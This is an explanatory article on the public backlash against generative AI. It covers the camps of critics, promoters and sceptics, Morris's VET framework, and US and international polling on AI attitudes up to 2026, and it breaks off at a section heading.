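# The public backlash against AI: how critics, promoters and sceptics shape one another

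## The camps and what they disagree about

The backlash against AI is the organised or widespread hostile reaction to artificial intelligence, the companies that make it and the people who use it. Its main target is generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, and it took shape after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It includes people who petition against a pro-AI speaker or campaign to stop a data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI), but not people who only doubt a chatbot's answers in private. Some participants think AI barely works, others think it works well enough to take their jobs, and some fear it will eventually kill everyone. Their opponents are company leaders, investors and enthusiasts who expect AI to cure diseases and make the world rich.

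### From ArtStation to the midterms

Visual artists were the first to protest. On 11 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the art platform DeviantArt launched an image generator and by default opted its members' work in as training data, the examples from which such a system learns. In early December, AI-generated images began appearing on the homepage of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional artists in games and film. Members responded by uploading a picture of a large red "no" sign to their own portfolios, as PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) described. Within a week they had posted it thousands of times and it dominated the site's trending page, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* (2022). The protesters said the generators depended on artists' labour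 taken without permission, which they called theft, and they did not want a site they used for networking to support AI-generated images.

The dispute over training data soon reached the courts, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 added a dispute over jobs. Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?*, which quotes at length from a June 2025 article in WIRED, traces creative workers' growing resistance to AI back to that strike and to copyright suits brought by publishers, artists and studios. The journalist Max Read, writing in his newsletter in early 2025, focused instead on changes in mood. He described a hype cycle that lasted through most of 2023, with loud forecasts of imminent upheaval. When the upheaval didn't arrive by the earliest predicted dates, and many AI products turned out to be bad, anti-AI feeling on social media grew to match the hype, and people in creative fields who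 admitted to using AI were harshly criticised. By the time he wrote, he saw a "backlash to the A.I. backlash" starting, led by columnists who thought the dismissals of AI had gone too far. He acknowledged that part of this account was anecdotal.

The movement's favourite insult, "slop", also came from these years. It means low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. *A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, by the blogger chluebi, connects slop to spam, because spammers have always needed fresh content to get past filters and can now generate it with AI. By May 2026 the word was familiar enough that *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) listed "never-ending slop in our social media feeds" among the obvious reasons for resentment without defining it.

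By 2025 the hostility had reached people with no stake in art. The WIRED article found parents worried about their children's mental health, couples worried about chatbot addiction, and rural residents angry at the fossil-fuel generators that power nearby data centres. Futurism's *Silicon Sour*, a review of that year, describes small towns across the United States organising against data centres over pollution and electricity bills. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 "amid resistance from communities", according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Other causes may have contributed, and the count does not show how many projects local opposition stopped.

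In May 2026 students at several campuses booed commencement speakers who brought up AI. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, attributed part of the anger to the job market, where unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, which blocks new construction for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid. As *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) pointed out, the state had almost none, so it presumably gave up little at first.

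In August, candidates in the midterm elections were campaigning against data centres, and the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the opposition a "bottom up, organic movement" (New York Times, quoted in Alexander, *American opposition to AI grows*, 2026). In September, *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) described a contest between state regulation and federal preemption, meaning national law that overrides state law.

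### Three questions that people run together

An ArtStation member, a booing graduate and a resident who wants the generators gone are angry about different things, and they could disagree sharply about AI. It helps to separate three questions. Does AI work, meaning that systems do what their makers say, are reliable enough to use, and keep improving? Does it pay, meaning that the companies can earn enough to justify what they spend? Does it harm workers, artists, the environment, minorities or, at the extreme, humanity as a whole?

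Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A coding assistant can be excellent and still lose its maker money on every customer. A hiring tool can be bad at picking candidates, harm the people it wrongly rejects, and still make its vendor a good profit. The artists' case shows this most clearly, because better technology strengthens their complaint. As chluebi observes, models that produce only bad pictures threaten only the jobs that consist of making bad pictures, but many more illustrators have reason to worry once the models can draw hands.

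People often blur these distinctions in ordinary conversation. One commenter on Read's post, a self-described Luddite (after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s), had found a chatbot handy for choosing an outfit and brainstorming a project, but still called AI "fake". The commenter explained that the word referred to the industry, with its "upside-down economics", and not to the software. A casual reader would have thought the remark was about capability rather than profit. chluebi suspects that much of the confusion has a deeper cause, and that supporters and opponents alike switch from one argument to another as long as they can keep their verdict, "AI good" or "AI bad". This is one blogger's impression, but it could be tested.

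### The VET framework

The most developed attempt to sort this commentary is *VET* (2026), by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris of the University of Washington. It rates what people say about AI on three dimensions, whose initials give the framework its name.

Valence is how good or bad a writer thinks AI is. It covers expected effects, such as job loss or faster medical research, attitudes carried over from other subjects, such as capitalism or Donald Trump, and any motives the writer ascribes to the machines. Effectiveness is how well the writer thinks AI performs, including how often it errs, how consistently it behaves, and how it compares with people. Morris adds that these judgements mean more against a baseline, usually what a typical or expert human manages on the same task. Trajectory is how fast the writer expects the technology, its adoption and its effects to change,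 and each of these can lag behind the one before. In drug development, Morris's example, AI may speed up the search for candidate compounds while patient trials and regulatory approval take as long as ever.

Most commentators who think AI is effective also think it is improving fast, so Morris combines effectiveness and trajectory into one axis of her diagram. This gives her a two-by-two grid with one narrative in each corner.

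**Hype** takes a positive view of AI as a powerful, fast-moving technology. One of her examples is "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Such writing typically promises artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at nearly every task, within a few years, and abundance soon after.

The **doom** camp also expects AI to become powerful quickly, but thinks the outcome will be catastrophic. Its representative text, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals, be able to defeat humans in pursuing them, and be too complex for anyone to control.

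**Denial** combines negative valence with weak technology and slow progress. Morris's lead example is *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In her summary, Bender and Hanna hold that AI can never have the richness of human intellect and experience, and that chatbots are "stochastic parrots", programs that use statistics to produce fluent text without understanding it. They reject the term "artificial intelligence" as misleading and prefer "synthetic text-extruding machines". They also discourage people from using chatbots, partly because the systems absorb racial bias from their training data. Morris is summarising a view she opposes, and she dismisses much of it as semantic. The book's subtitle, *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*, suggests that "con" refers at least as much to the way AI is sold as to the software itself.

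**Normalcy** is the mildest of the four camps. It is neutral to positive about AI, considers it moderately effective and expects it to advance slowly. Its main text is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They mean the title as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

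The corners fit texts better than people. In 2023 Amodei signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and so did Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose writing Morris also files under Hype. She suggests that some signatories meant only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, and that press coverage made the statement seem urgent. Even so, one person can write for two corners. Morris chose the examples for VET by hand and did not test whether different readers would sort the same article the same way, and she wrote the paper to argue that all four narratives exaggerate. She limits it to the United States, noting that attitudes in China and parts of the Global South are quite different.

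### Why "normal" is the hard case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case for normalcy is that AI takes effect in stages and the last one is slow, though readers on every side tend to mistake it for a claim that AI is weak. Researchers improve a model's capabilities, companies build products on them, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations, laws and working habits adapt. Narayanan's standard example, which he repeated in a July talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The gains came after some 40 years, once they had rearranged the whole building around the assembly line.

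On this view, a stunning new model barely changes the forecast. In a guide on their newsletter, renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay, the two complained about readers who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They wrote that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The July talk included a measurement that fits this view. Over roughly two years of model releases, the accuracy of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) rose sharply on the benchmarks Narayanan's team used, while their reliability, which includes doing the same thing twice and noticing their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

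Morris thinks the evidence already counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. She cites AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model after it found a large number of critical security flaws. The mathematics is evidence of capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to grant. The security flaws are harder for them to answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that attackers can do damage without first reorganising a workplace around AI, so the factory analogy does not apply to them. Their case on misuse rests instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences in time. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but disagreed about danger. Others reject the whole argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry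 about catastrophic AI gather, suggests that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

### What the grid leaves out

VET has no axis for money. Morris mentions investment only in passing, as a resource that writers in the Denial corner consider wasted, and the omission makes some of her classifications odd. Her other main example of Denial is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, who believes that the current technical approach will never succeed and that researchers should combine it with explicit rules and logic. One of the two posts she cites by title is "Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent". A bubble concerns prices and revenue, and it can burst even when the technology works, as railway and internet investors learned. A reader can't record that difference using only valence, effectiveness and trajectory.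 VET also has no corner for the commenter who finds the chatbot handy but considers the industry fake.

The other gap concerns people who think AI is harmful because it is capable. Maggie Simmons, a graduating student at the University of Denver, told NPR she would probably have joined the booing. In Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), she says that AI is hurting the planet and harming Black and minority communities, and that in the future it "is going to take" her classmates' jobs. Negative valence and strong effectiveness should put her in the Doom corner, but Morris defines Doom in terms of extinction and mass catastrophe, and Simmons mentions neither. Denial doesn't fit her either, because she expects AI to take over jobs. *The anti-AI uprising is here* (2026), by the British writer Sam Bright, covers the whole range of objections, starting with unpaid use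 of copyrighted work, moving on to energy and water and then to whole industries disappearing, and ending with the possibility that AI "may simply kill us all".

A single scale from good to bad lumps together complaints that have little to do with one another. An earlier scheme by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, which Morris wants to improve on, at least separated "immediate risk" from "existential risk". chluebi's homemade list does better still, because it sorts by grievance: AI is empty hype, AI is stealing, AI is spam, AI is scarily effective. People can complain about stealing and spam without taking a view on how good the technology is, and those two complaints have made up a large part of the backlash since 2022.

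### Names for the camps

The everyday names are worse than Morris's, since opponents coined or spread most of them. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with "boosters and doomers", labels few people use for themselves. "Denier" implies that the facts are settled and that anyone who still disagrees is just stubborn. In December 2024 the technology columnist Casey Newton wrote of an "AI is fake and sucks" crowd. Read noted that Newton named Marcus as a member and then conceded that Marcus doesn't quite say that. A tech worker commenting on Read's post objected that the phrase lets columnists avoid the real objections, such as those about who will keep the productivity gains.

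Some people do choose the label "sceptic", though they mean different things by it. Read calls himself an AI sceptic, but he uses AI to transcribe audio and grants that its output has become much more reliable since 2022. He objects to the idea of AGI. Narayanan, by contrast, told his audience in July, "We're not AI skeptics." The word becomes useful once it's clear what someone is sceptical about, so the table below names each camp according to the question it answers. A camp here is a loose group of commentators and followers who share a stance on AI and see themselves as opposed to others.

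| Name | Does AI work? | Does it pay? | Does it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Yes, and it is improving fast | Open | Good on balance |
| Capability sceptic | Much less well, or improving more slowly, than its makers say | Open | Open |
| Profit sceptic | Open | Not enough to justify the spending | Open |
| Harm critic | Open | Open | Yes, already |
| Risk warner | It is, or will be, very powerful | Open | It could cause a catastrophe |

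People argue publicly for all five positions, and one person can hold several. Bender and Hanna are capability sceptics and harm critics. Marcus is a capability sceptic who also writes as a profit sceptic, as does the newsletter writer Ed Zitron. Amodei is a promoter and a risk warner. Simmons is a harm critic but, judging by what she told NPR, not a capability sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who repeatedly say that both sides misread them, fit none of the rows well.

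People tend to fill in what the table marks as open. A bundle is a set of logically separate beliefs that people usually hold together. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same word for both their opponents' views and their own, and say that assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence "form a tight bundle within each worldview". Researchers can measure how tight a bundle is. The political scientist Philip Converse used the word constraint for how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others. Constraint is high if knowing that someone expects an AI crash lets an observer guess that the same person thinks chatbots are useless.

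Logic may account for some of that, and so may social influence. A cue is a signal from a trusted or distrusted person or group about which position to take. With one, a reader who has never looked into data centres' water use can still take a position on it. Followers also influence commentators. In audience capture, a commentator comes to say what followers reward with subscriptions or applause, and may end up with a fuller and firmer set of opinions than the one that first drew the audience.

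## What the wider public thinks

Pollsters survey people well outside the camps of critics, promoters and sceptics. In 2025 and 2026, US polls repeatedly found that more people were negative about AI than positive, with a large group in between and few enthusiasts.

Polls that pick people at random, known as probability samples, deserve more trust than opt-in polls, which take anyone who signs up and can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the question to its random panel, 3% agreed. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation that has tracked feelings about AI since 2021, recruits this panel mostly by writing to random addresses. Even so, after refusals and dropouts, only 3% of the people it originally approached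 responded to its February 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party and internet use, but weighting can't fully correct for whatever makes someone willing to fill in surveys for years.

### The balance of opinion

Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally (most recently reported in Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). It has also asked what AI will do to society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked about harm and good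 in people's day-to-day lives. NBC News asked registered voters one question about their feelings towards AI (reported by Gizmodo) and another about its risks and benefits (reported by The Washington Times, 2026).

| Poll (all 2026) | Sample | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
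| Gallup and Bentley, 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Effect on society | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| NBC News, in Gizmodo, 27 February–3 March | 1,000 voters | Feelings | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| NBC News, in The Washington Times, same poll | 1,000 voters | Risks or benefits | 57% | – | 34% |
| Quinnipiac, in Roser, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | – | 34% |

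The favourable share ranges from 9% to 34%, and much of that variation comes from the middle answer. A third to a half of Americans choose "both" when a poll offers it. In the NBC poll, the same voters answered both kinds of question. Many who felt neutral about AI evidently took a side when asked to weigh risks against benefits, with slightly more choosing the risks. (The two questions also differ in substance, so the middle answer may not explain the whole shift.) Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five probability-sample polls that Roser compared.

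People are more negative about some effects of AI than others. In April, Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reported a Fox News poll of voters in which "hurts" beat "helps" by 50 points on privacy and 35 on job creation, but by only 5 on people's daily lives. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described a public that was optimistic about AI in science, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing development but not stopping it. The same month, 73% told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk is real, which is a little strong, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer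 scientist at the university, who says Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others.

Nearly all of this polling concerns harm. Pollsters have asked much less about whether AI works or makes money. Gallup did ask Americans in 2023 and 2026 how AI compares with people at several tasks, including driving, medical advice and hiring recommendations. They still rated AI worse at every task in 2026, but the share saying so had fallen by five to seven points for driving, financial advice and medical advice. The share who think AI does more harm than good barely changed over the same period, from 40% to 39%. The closest pollsters have come to asking about profitability is an Economist/YouGov poll from February, in which a majority said companies are investing too much in AI (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's panel is opt-in, and people can think the spending is excessive for reasons unrelated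 to profit.

Press accounts often leave out people with neutral or mixed views. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) described American adults as overwhelmingly negative, based on the Pew survey in which 40% expected AI to harm society and 31% expected equal amounts of good and bad. Gizmodo's article on the NBC poll began "People really hate artificial intelligence", but it did report that 27% were neutral. It also ranked AI below the immigration enforcement agency ICE and above only Iran and the Democratic Party. Such rankings use net scores, the positive share minus the negative. AI scored −20 and the Democratic Party −22 (Fortune, 2026), a gap well within the sampling error of a 1,000-person poll.

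### When opinion soured, and among whom

In Pew's surveys, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021 but treats the results as one trend. Roser correctly notes that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, but the ratio had already reached five to one by 2023.

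Other questions show a more recent decline. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives was up 11 points in a year in Quinnipiac's March poll. Pew found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expect this within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Opinion is therefore mostly worse than in 2025, but the overall verdict has hardly changed since 2023.

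Pew's flat line also hides a change in who is worried. These are the shares more concerned than excited, by age:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Worry among adults under 30 rose 16 points in two years, while worry among those aged 50 to 64 fell 12 points in three years, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The rise among younger adults is better supported, because Gallup found a similar trend. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. Gallup doesn't confirm the fall in worry among those aged 50 to 64, and reports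 that negative views increased in every age group.

The students who booed in May were less unusual than they may have looked. Young adults had been among the least worried about AI, but by the summer of 2026 they were about as worried as other age groups. They are also the heaviest users of chatbots.

The difference between men and women is steadier. In Pew's February survey, 43% of women expected AI to harm society and 11% expected it to do good, compared with 36% and 22% of men. Men were almost evenly divided on how AI would affect their own lives (29% positive, 27% negative), while women were negative by about two to one. Women were also more likely to say AI is advancing too quickly (68% to 58%). Lack of contact with the technology can't explain much of this. Men had been 11 points more likely to use chatbots two years earlier, but by February 50% of men and 47% of women used them. More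 of the men used them daily.

### Whether the parties have begun to divide

Democrats and Republicans have recently diverged slightly in their concern about AI. In 2023 Republicans were the more worried party. Over the next two years, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by nine points, while the share of Democrats continued to rise, from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned.

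The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. They use chatbots at almost the same rate (50% and 49%) and differ by six points on whether AI will harm society. In May, 59% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 46% of Republicans told YouGov they were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect (YouGov, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll found a similar gap between the parties over AI's threat to jobs, 61% against 47% (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*). The widest gap is over the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow's (2026) report for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, covers a poll of 2,140 adults in late September. Majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

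Some of the change probably reflects who is president, since people asked about the government are partly rating the administration. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. But the parties have also diverged on AI companies. In 2024, about 60% of each party had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans did. The change of president is a less likely explanation for this, unless voters now associate the companies with Trump.

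Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Asked in September which party they trusted to handle it better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Labow also reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and innovation. They disagreed about the environment and competition with other countries, as they had before AI.

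### A lean or a split

Public opinion can be negative on balance because most people are somewhere between neutral and worried and few are favourable, or because people are split into two large groups with opposite views and hardly anyone is between them. Net scores don't distinguish the two. NBC's figures of 26% positive and 46% negative give a net score of −20, and so would 40% positive and 60% negative with no one in the middle. Politicians facing a split public would meet strong opposition whatever they did.

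American opinion on AI leans negative rather than being evenly split. When people can choose a middle answer, only 9% to 26% are favourable, and their support is lukewarm. In the October Ipsos poll that Roser cites, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". No large demographic group is clearly enthusiastic. Asian Americans and people with high incomes come closest. Among Asian Americans, 41% expect AI to be good for them personally and 20% expect it to be bad; among high earners, the figures are 34% and 24%. But when Pew asked about society, 33% of high earners were negative and 23% positive. Asian Americans were only slightly positive, at 30% to 24%, with a sampling error of nearly six points on each figure.

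The partisan lean could still become a split if Republicans kept warming to AI while Democrats cooled, but this hasn't happened consistently. Republicans trust businesses with AI more than other political groups do, yet their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop Gallup found in any group. These polls all measure opinions of AI itself, and people could be much more hostile toward someone who uses it or refuses to.

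### A loud minority and a quiet majority?

Widespread use of AI is a reason to dismiss the critics as a noisy few only if most people use it and most users are content with it.

Most Americans have tried AI and perhaps a quarter use it regularly, though estimates depend on what counts as use. In February, 49% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question differently. YouGov found that 63% had used AI at some point, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Pew found that 24% use chatbots daily, and YouGov that 23% use AI regularly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% in seven months, between April and November 2025.

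The second condition fails because most chatbot users don't expect AI to be good for society. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults use chatbots and 16% expect AI to be good for society. Even if everyone in that 16% used chatbots, they would make up only a third of users. The rest expect harm, expect a mixture or aren't sure. More adults, 23%, expect AI to be good for their own lives, but even if they all used chatbots, they would still make up less than half of users.

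Users who dislike AI are common, too. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% think AI will harm society. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults are in both groups. The real share is probably far larger, because it would be 14% only if every non-user thought AI will harm society. By the same reasoning, at least 21% of the Americans in YouGov's February poll have used AI and have little or no trust in it.

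Someone can find a chatbot handy for summarising a report and still expect the technology to put a colleague out of work, without being inconsistent. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it, so most users seem to get something out of them. Rutgers researchers found that people are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. Some of the 38% of employed adults who use chatbots at work may also do so reluctantly, as the polls don't separate those who chose to from those whose employers expect it.

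Among the half of Americans who don't use chatbots, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of privacy and accuracy, so it would be wrong to count the whole group as boycotters. But Pew offered them only five possible reasons, and a moral objection to AI wasn't among them, so a boycott would have been hard to spot. Ignorance also doesn't explain the criticism of AI. Americans who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than those who have heard a little to expect good from it (20% against 13%), but about as likely to expect harm (39% against 41%).

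The "loud minority" claim is partly right. People who are strongly hostile to AI are a minority (17%, according to Ipsos), and those who go to protests are presumably fewer still. Campaigners who want AI stopped altogether also want to go further than most of the public does. But there is no contented majority. The people who love AI are a much smaller minority, and the large middle group shares the critics' worries more than the promoters' hopes, at least on jobs and the pace of development.

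### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI internationally. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, according to IT-Online. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The share was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

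Pew Research Center often found less concern about AI abroad, but it found enthusiasm much less often. No more than three in ten adults in any country surveyed were mainly excited. In South Korea, where concern was low, more than half of adults must have been neither mainly concerned nor mainly excited, and most of them presumably felt both concern and excitement.

Two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, produced different but compatible results. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern across the countries, though worry is high in Western ones. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general and pessimism about its effect on jobs and inequality.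 People can be hopeful about a technology and still expect it to put others out of work, much as Americans told CBS they were hopeful about science and worried about jobs.

Both surveys found more worry in richer countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries. The United States was the third most pessimistic of the 37 countries, with 71% expecting fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Income can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich but was the least concerned country in the 2025 survey, while Brazil, a middle-income country, was among the most concerned.

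## Whether beliefs about capability, profit and harm go together

Whether AI works, whether it is profitable and whether it does harm are three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. A couple of these are easy to find in published commentary, and others hardly appear. If people decided each question separately, all eight should have defenders.

### The eight positions

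A common combination of beliefs is that AI doesn't work, isn't profitable and does harm. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, an economics research organisation, makes all three claims. It calls the strategy of building ever larger language models (the systems behind chatbots) a dead end, objects to the models' "tremendous economic and environmental cost", and disputes the industry's view that the boom is not a bubble. Other writers make two of the three claims. The economist Servaas Storm argued in a 2025 working paper for the same institute that generative AI had peaked and that the bubble was about to burst. Jutel (2026), in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, calls the industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources" that depends on monopolising human creative work.

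Promoters often present the opposite set of beliefs. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* attacks a blog post by someone who sells automation software. The seller describes leaving an AI alone for four hours and coming back to finished work that needed no corrections, and never meaningfully acknowledges any harm. The seller may not hold the whole set of beliefs, though, because leaving harms out is different from denying them.

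| Does it work? | Does it pay? | Does it do harm? | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Promoters who expect abundance |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dario Amodei, who sells AI and warns about it |
| Yes | No | No | Investors who like the technology but not the share prices |
| Yes | No | Yes | The self-described Luddite who found a chatbot handy and the industry's economics "upside-down" |
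| No | Yes | Yes | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, if the con they describe makes money |
| No | Yes | No | Hardly anyone in public |
| No | No | Yes | The Institute for New Economic Thinking article |
| No | No | No | Hardly anyone in public |

Most of these placements are rough, because few people answer all three questions in one place. The publisher's description of *The AI Con* answers "LOL" to the question of whether AI will replace all our jobs, and accuses companies of using hype to justify data theft and to make work worse. That covers capability and harm, but not profit. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, thinks AI tools can be handy for some things, but not handy enough to justify the harmful ways companies develop them. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a taxonomy of the critics, describes a wing who "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake" and who see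 it as powerful and dangerous. It mentions Bender in connection with that wing, but warns that people move between wings. Meredith Ringel Morris puts Bender under Denial, so careful readers can disagree about which row a person belongs in.

The two nearly empty rows both describe people who think AI is weak and harmless. Someone with that opinion has little reason to write about it. The opinion may still be common in private. Six in ten of the Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Commentary is therefore a poor guide to how the public's beliefs combine, because the people who would weaken the pattern mostly don't join the debate.

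Beliefs about AI's capability, profitability and harm aren't perfectly independent. "Harm" covers so much that a person can believe AI is harmful whatever they think of its capability, but some particular harms depend on how well it works. A superintelligence can only threaten humanity if AI works extremely well, and AI can only flood the internet with bad articles if it writes badly. Job losses are possible either way, because an employer can replace staff with a system that is worse but cheaper.

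### How to measure a bundle

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared constraint, or how well one belief predicts another, in candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and a cross-section of voters. Both groups answered similar questions on issues including jobs, education, housing, racial discrimination in employment and foreign aid. Converse calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions went together.

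The average coefficient between two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the voters. Between a domestic and a foreign issue, it was 0.25 among the candidates and 0.11 among the voters. The candidates' opinions on different subjects were therefore slightly more connected than the voters' opinions on similar ones. Some of the public's opinions also went together in ways a newspaper reader would not have expected. Americans who wanted more government welfare services also tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

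Researchers today usually measure constraint with the correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. At either extreme, one answer predicts the other exactly: high scores on one question go with high scores on the other at +1, and with low scores at −1. At 0, knowing one answer doesn't help in a straight-line prediction of the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. Converse used a different coefficient, designed for ranked answers, so the 1958 figures can't be compared directly with modern ones.

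When there are many questions, there are too many pairs of answers to compare one by one, so researchers use factor analysis. It takes the correlations between all the pairs and looks for a smaller number of underlying scores that would roughly reproduce them. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and statistics, a single score for mathematical ability will account for much of the correlation between the subjects. Converse thought the 1958 voters' answers had too little structure to make factor analysis worthwhile.

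Converse distinguished correlations of this kind, which describe beliefs at one moment, from dynamic constraint, in which changing one belief forces a change in another. The difference matters to anyone hoping to change a set of related beliefs by arguing against one of them. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran survey experiments that shifted people's opinions on one issue and then measured their opinions on related issues. The related opinions moved little or not at all, even among political elites, whose opinions were otherwise consistent. The experiments used convenience samples and political topics other than AI. If the result carries over to AI, though, a critic who comes to accept that chatbots work well won't necessarily become less concerned about their harms.

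### Sixteen worries that rise and fall together

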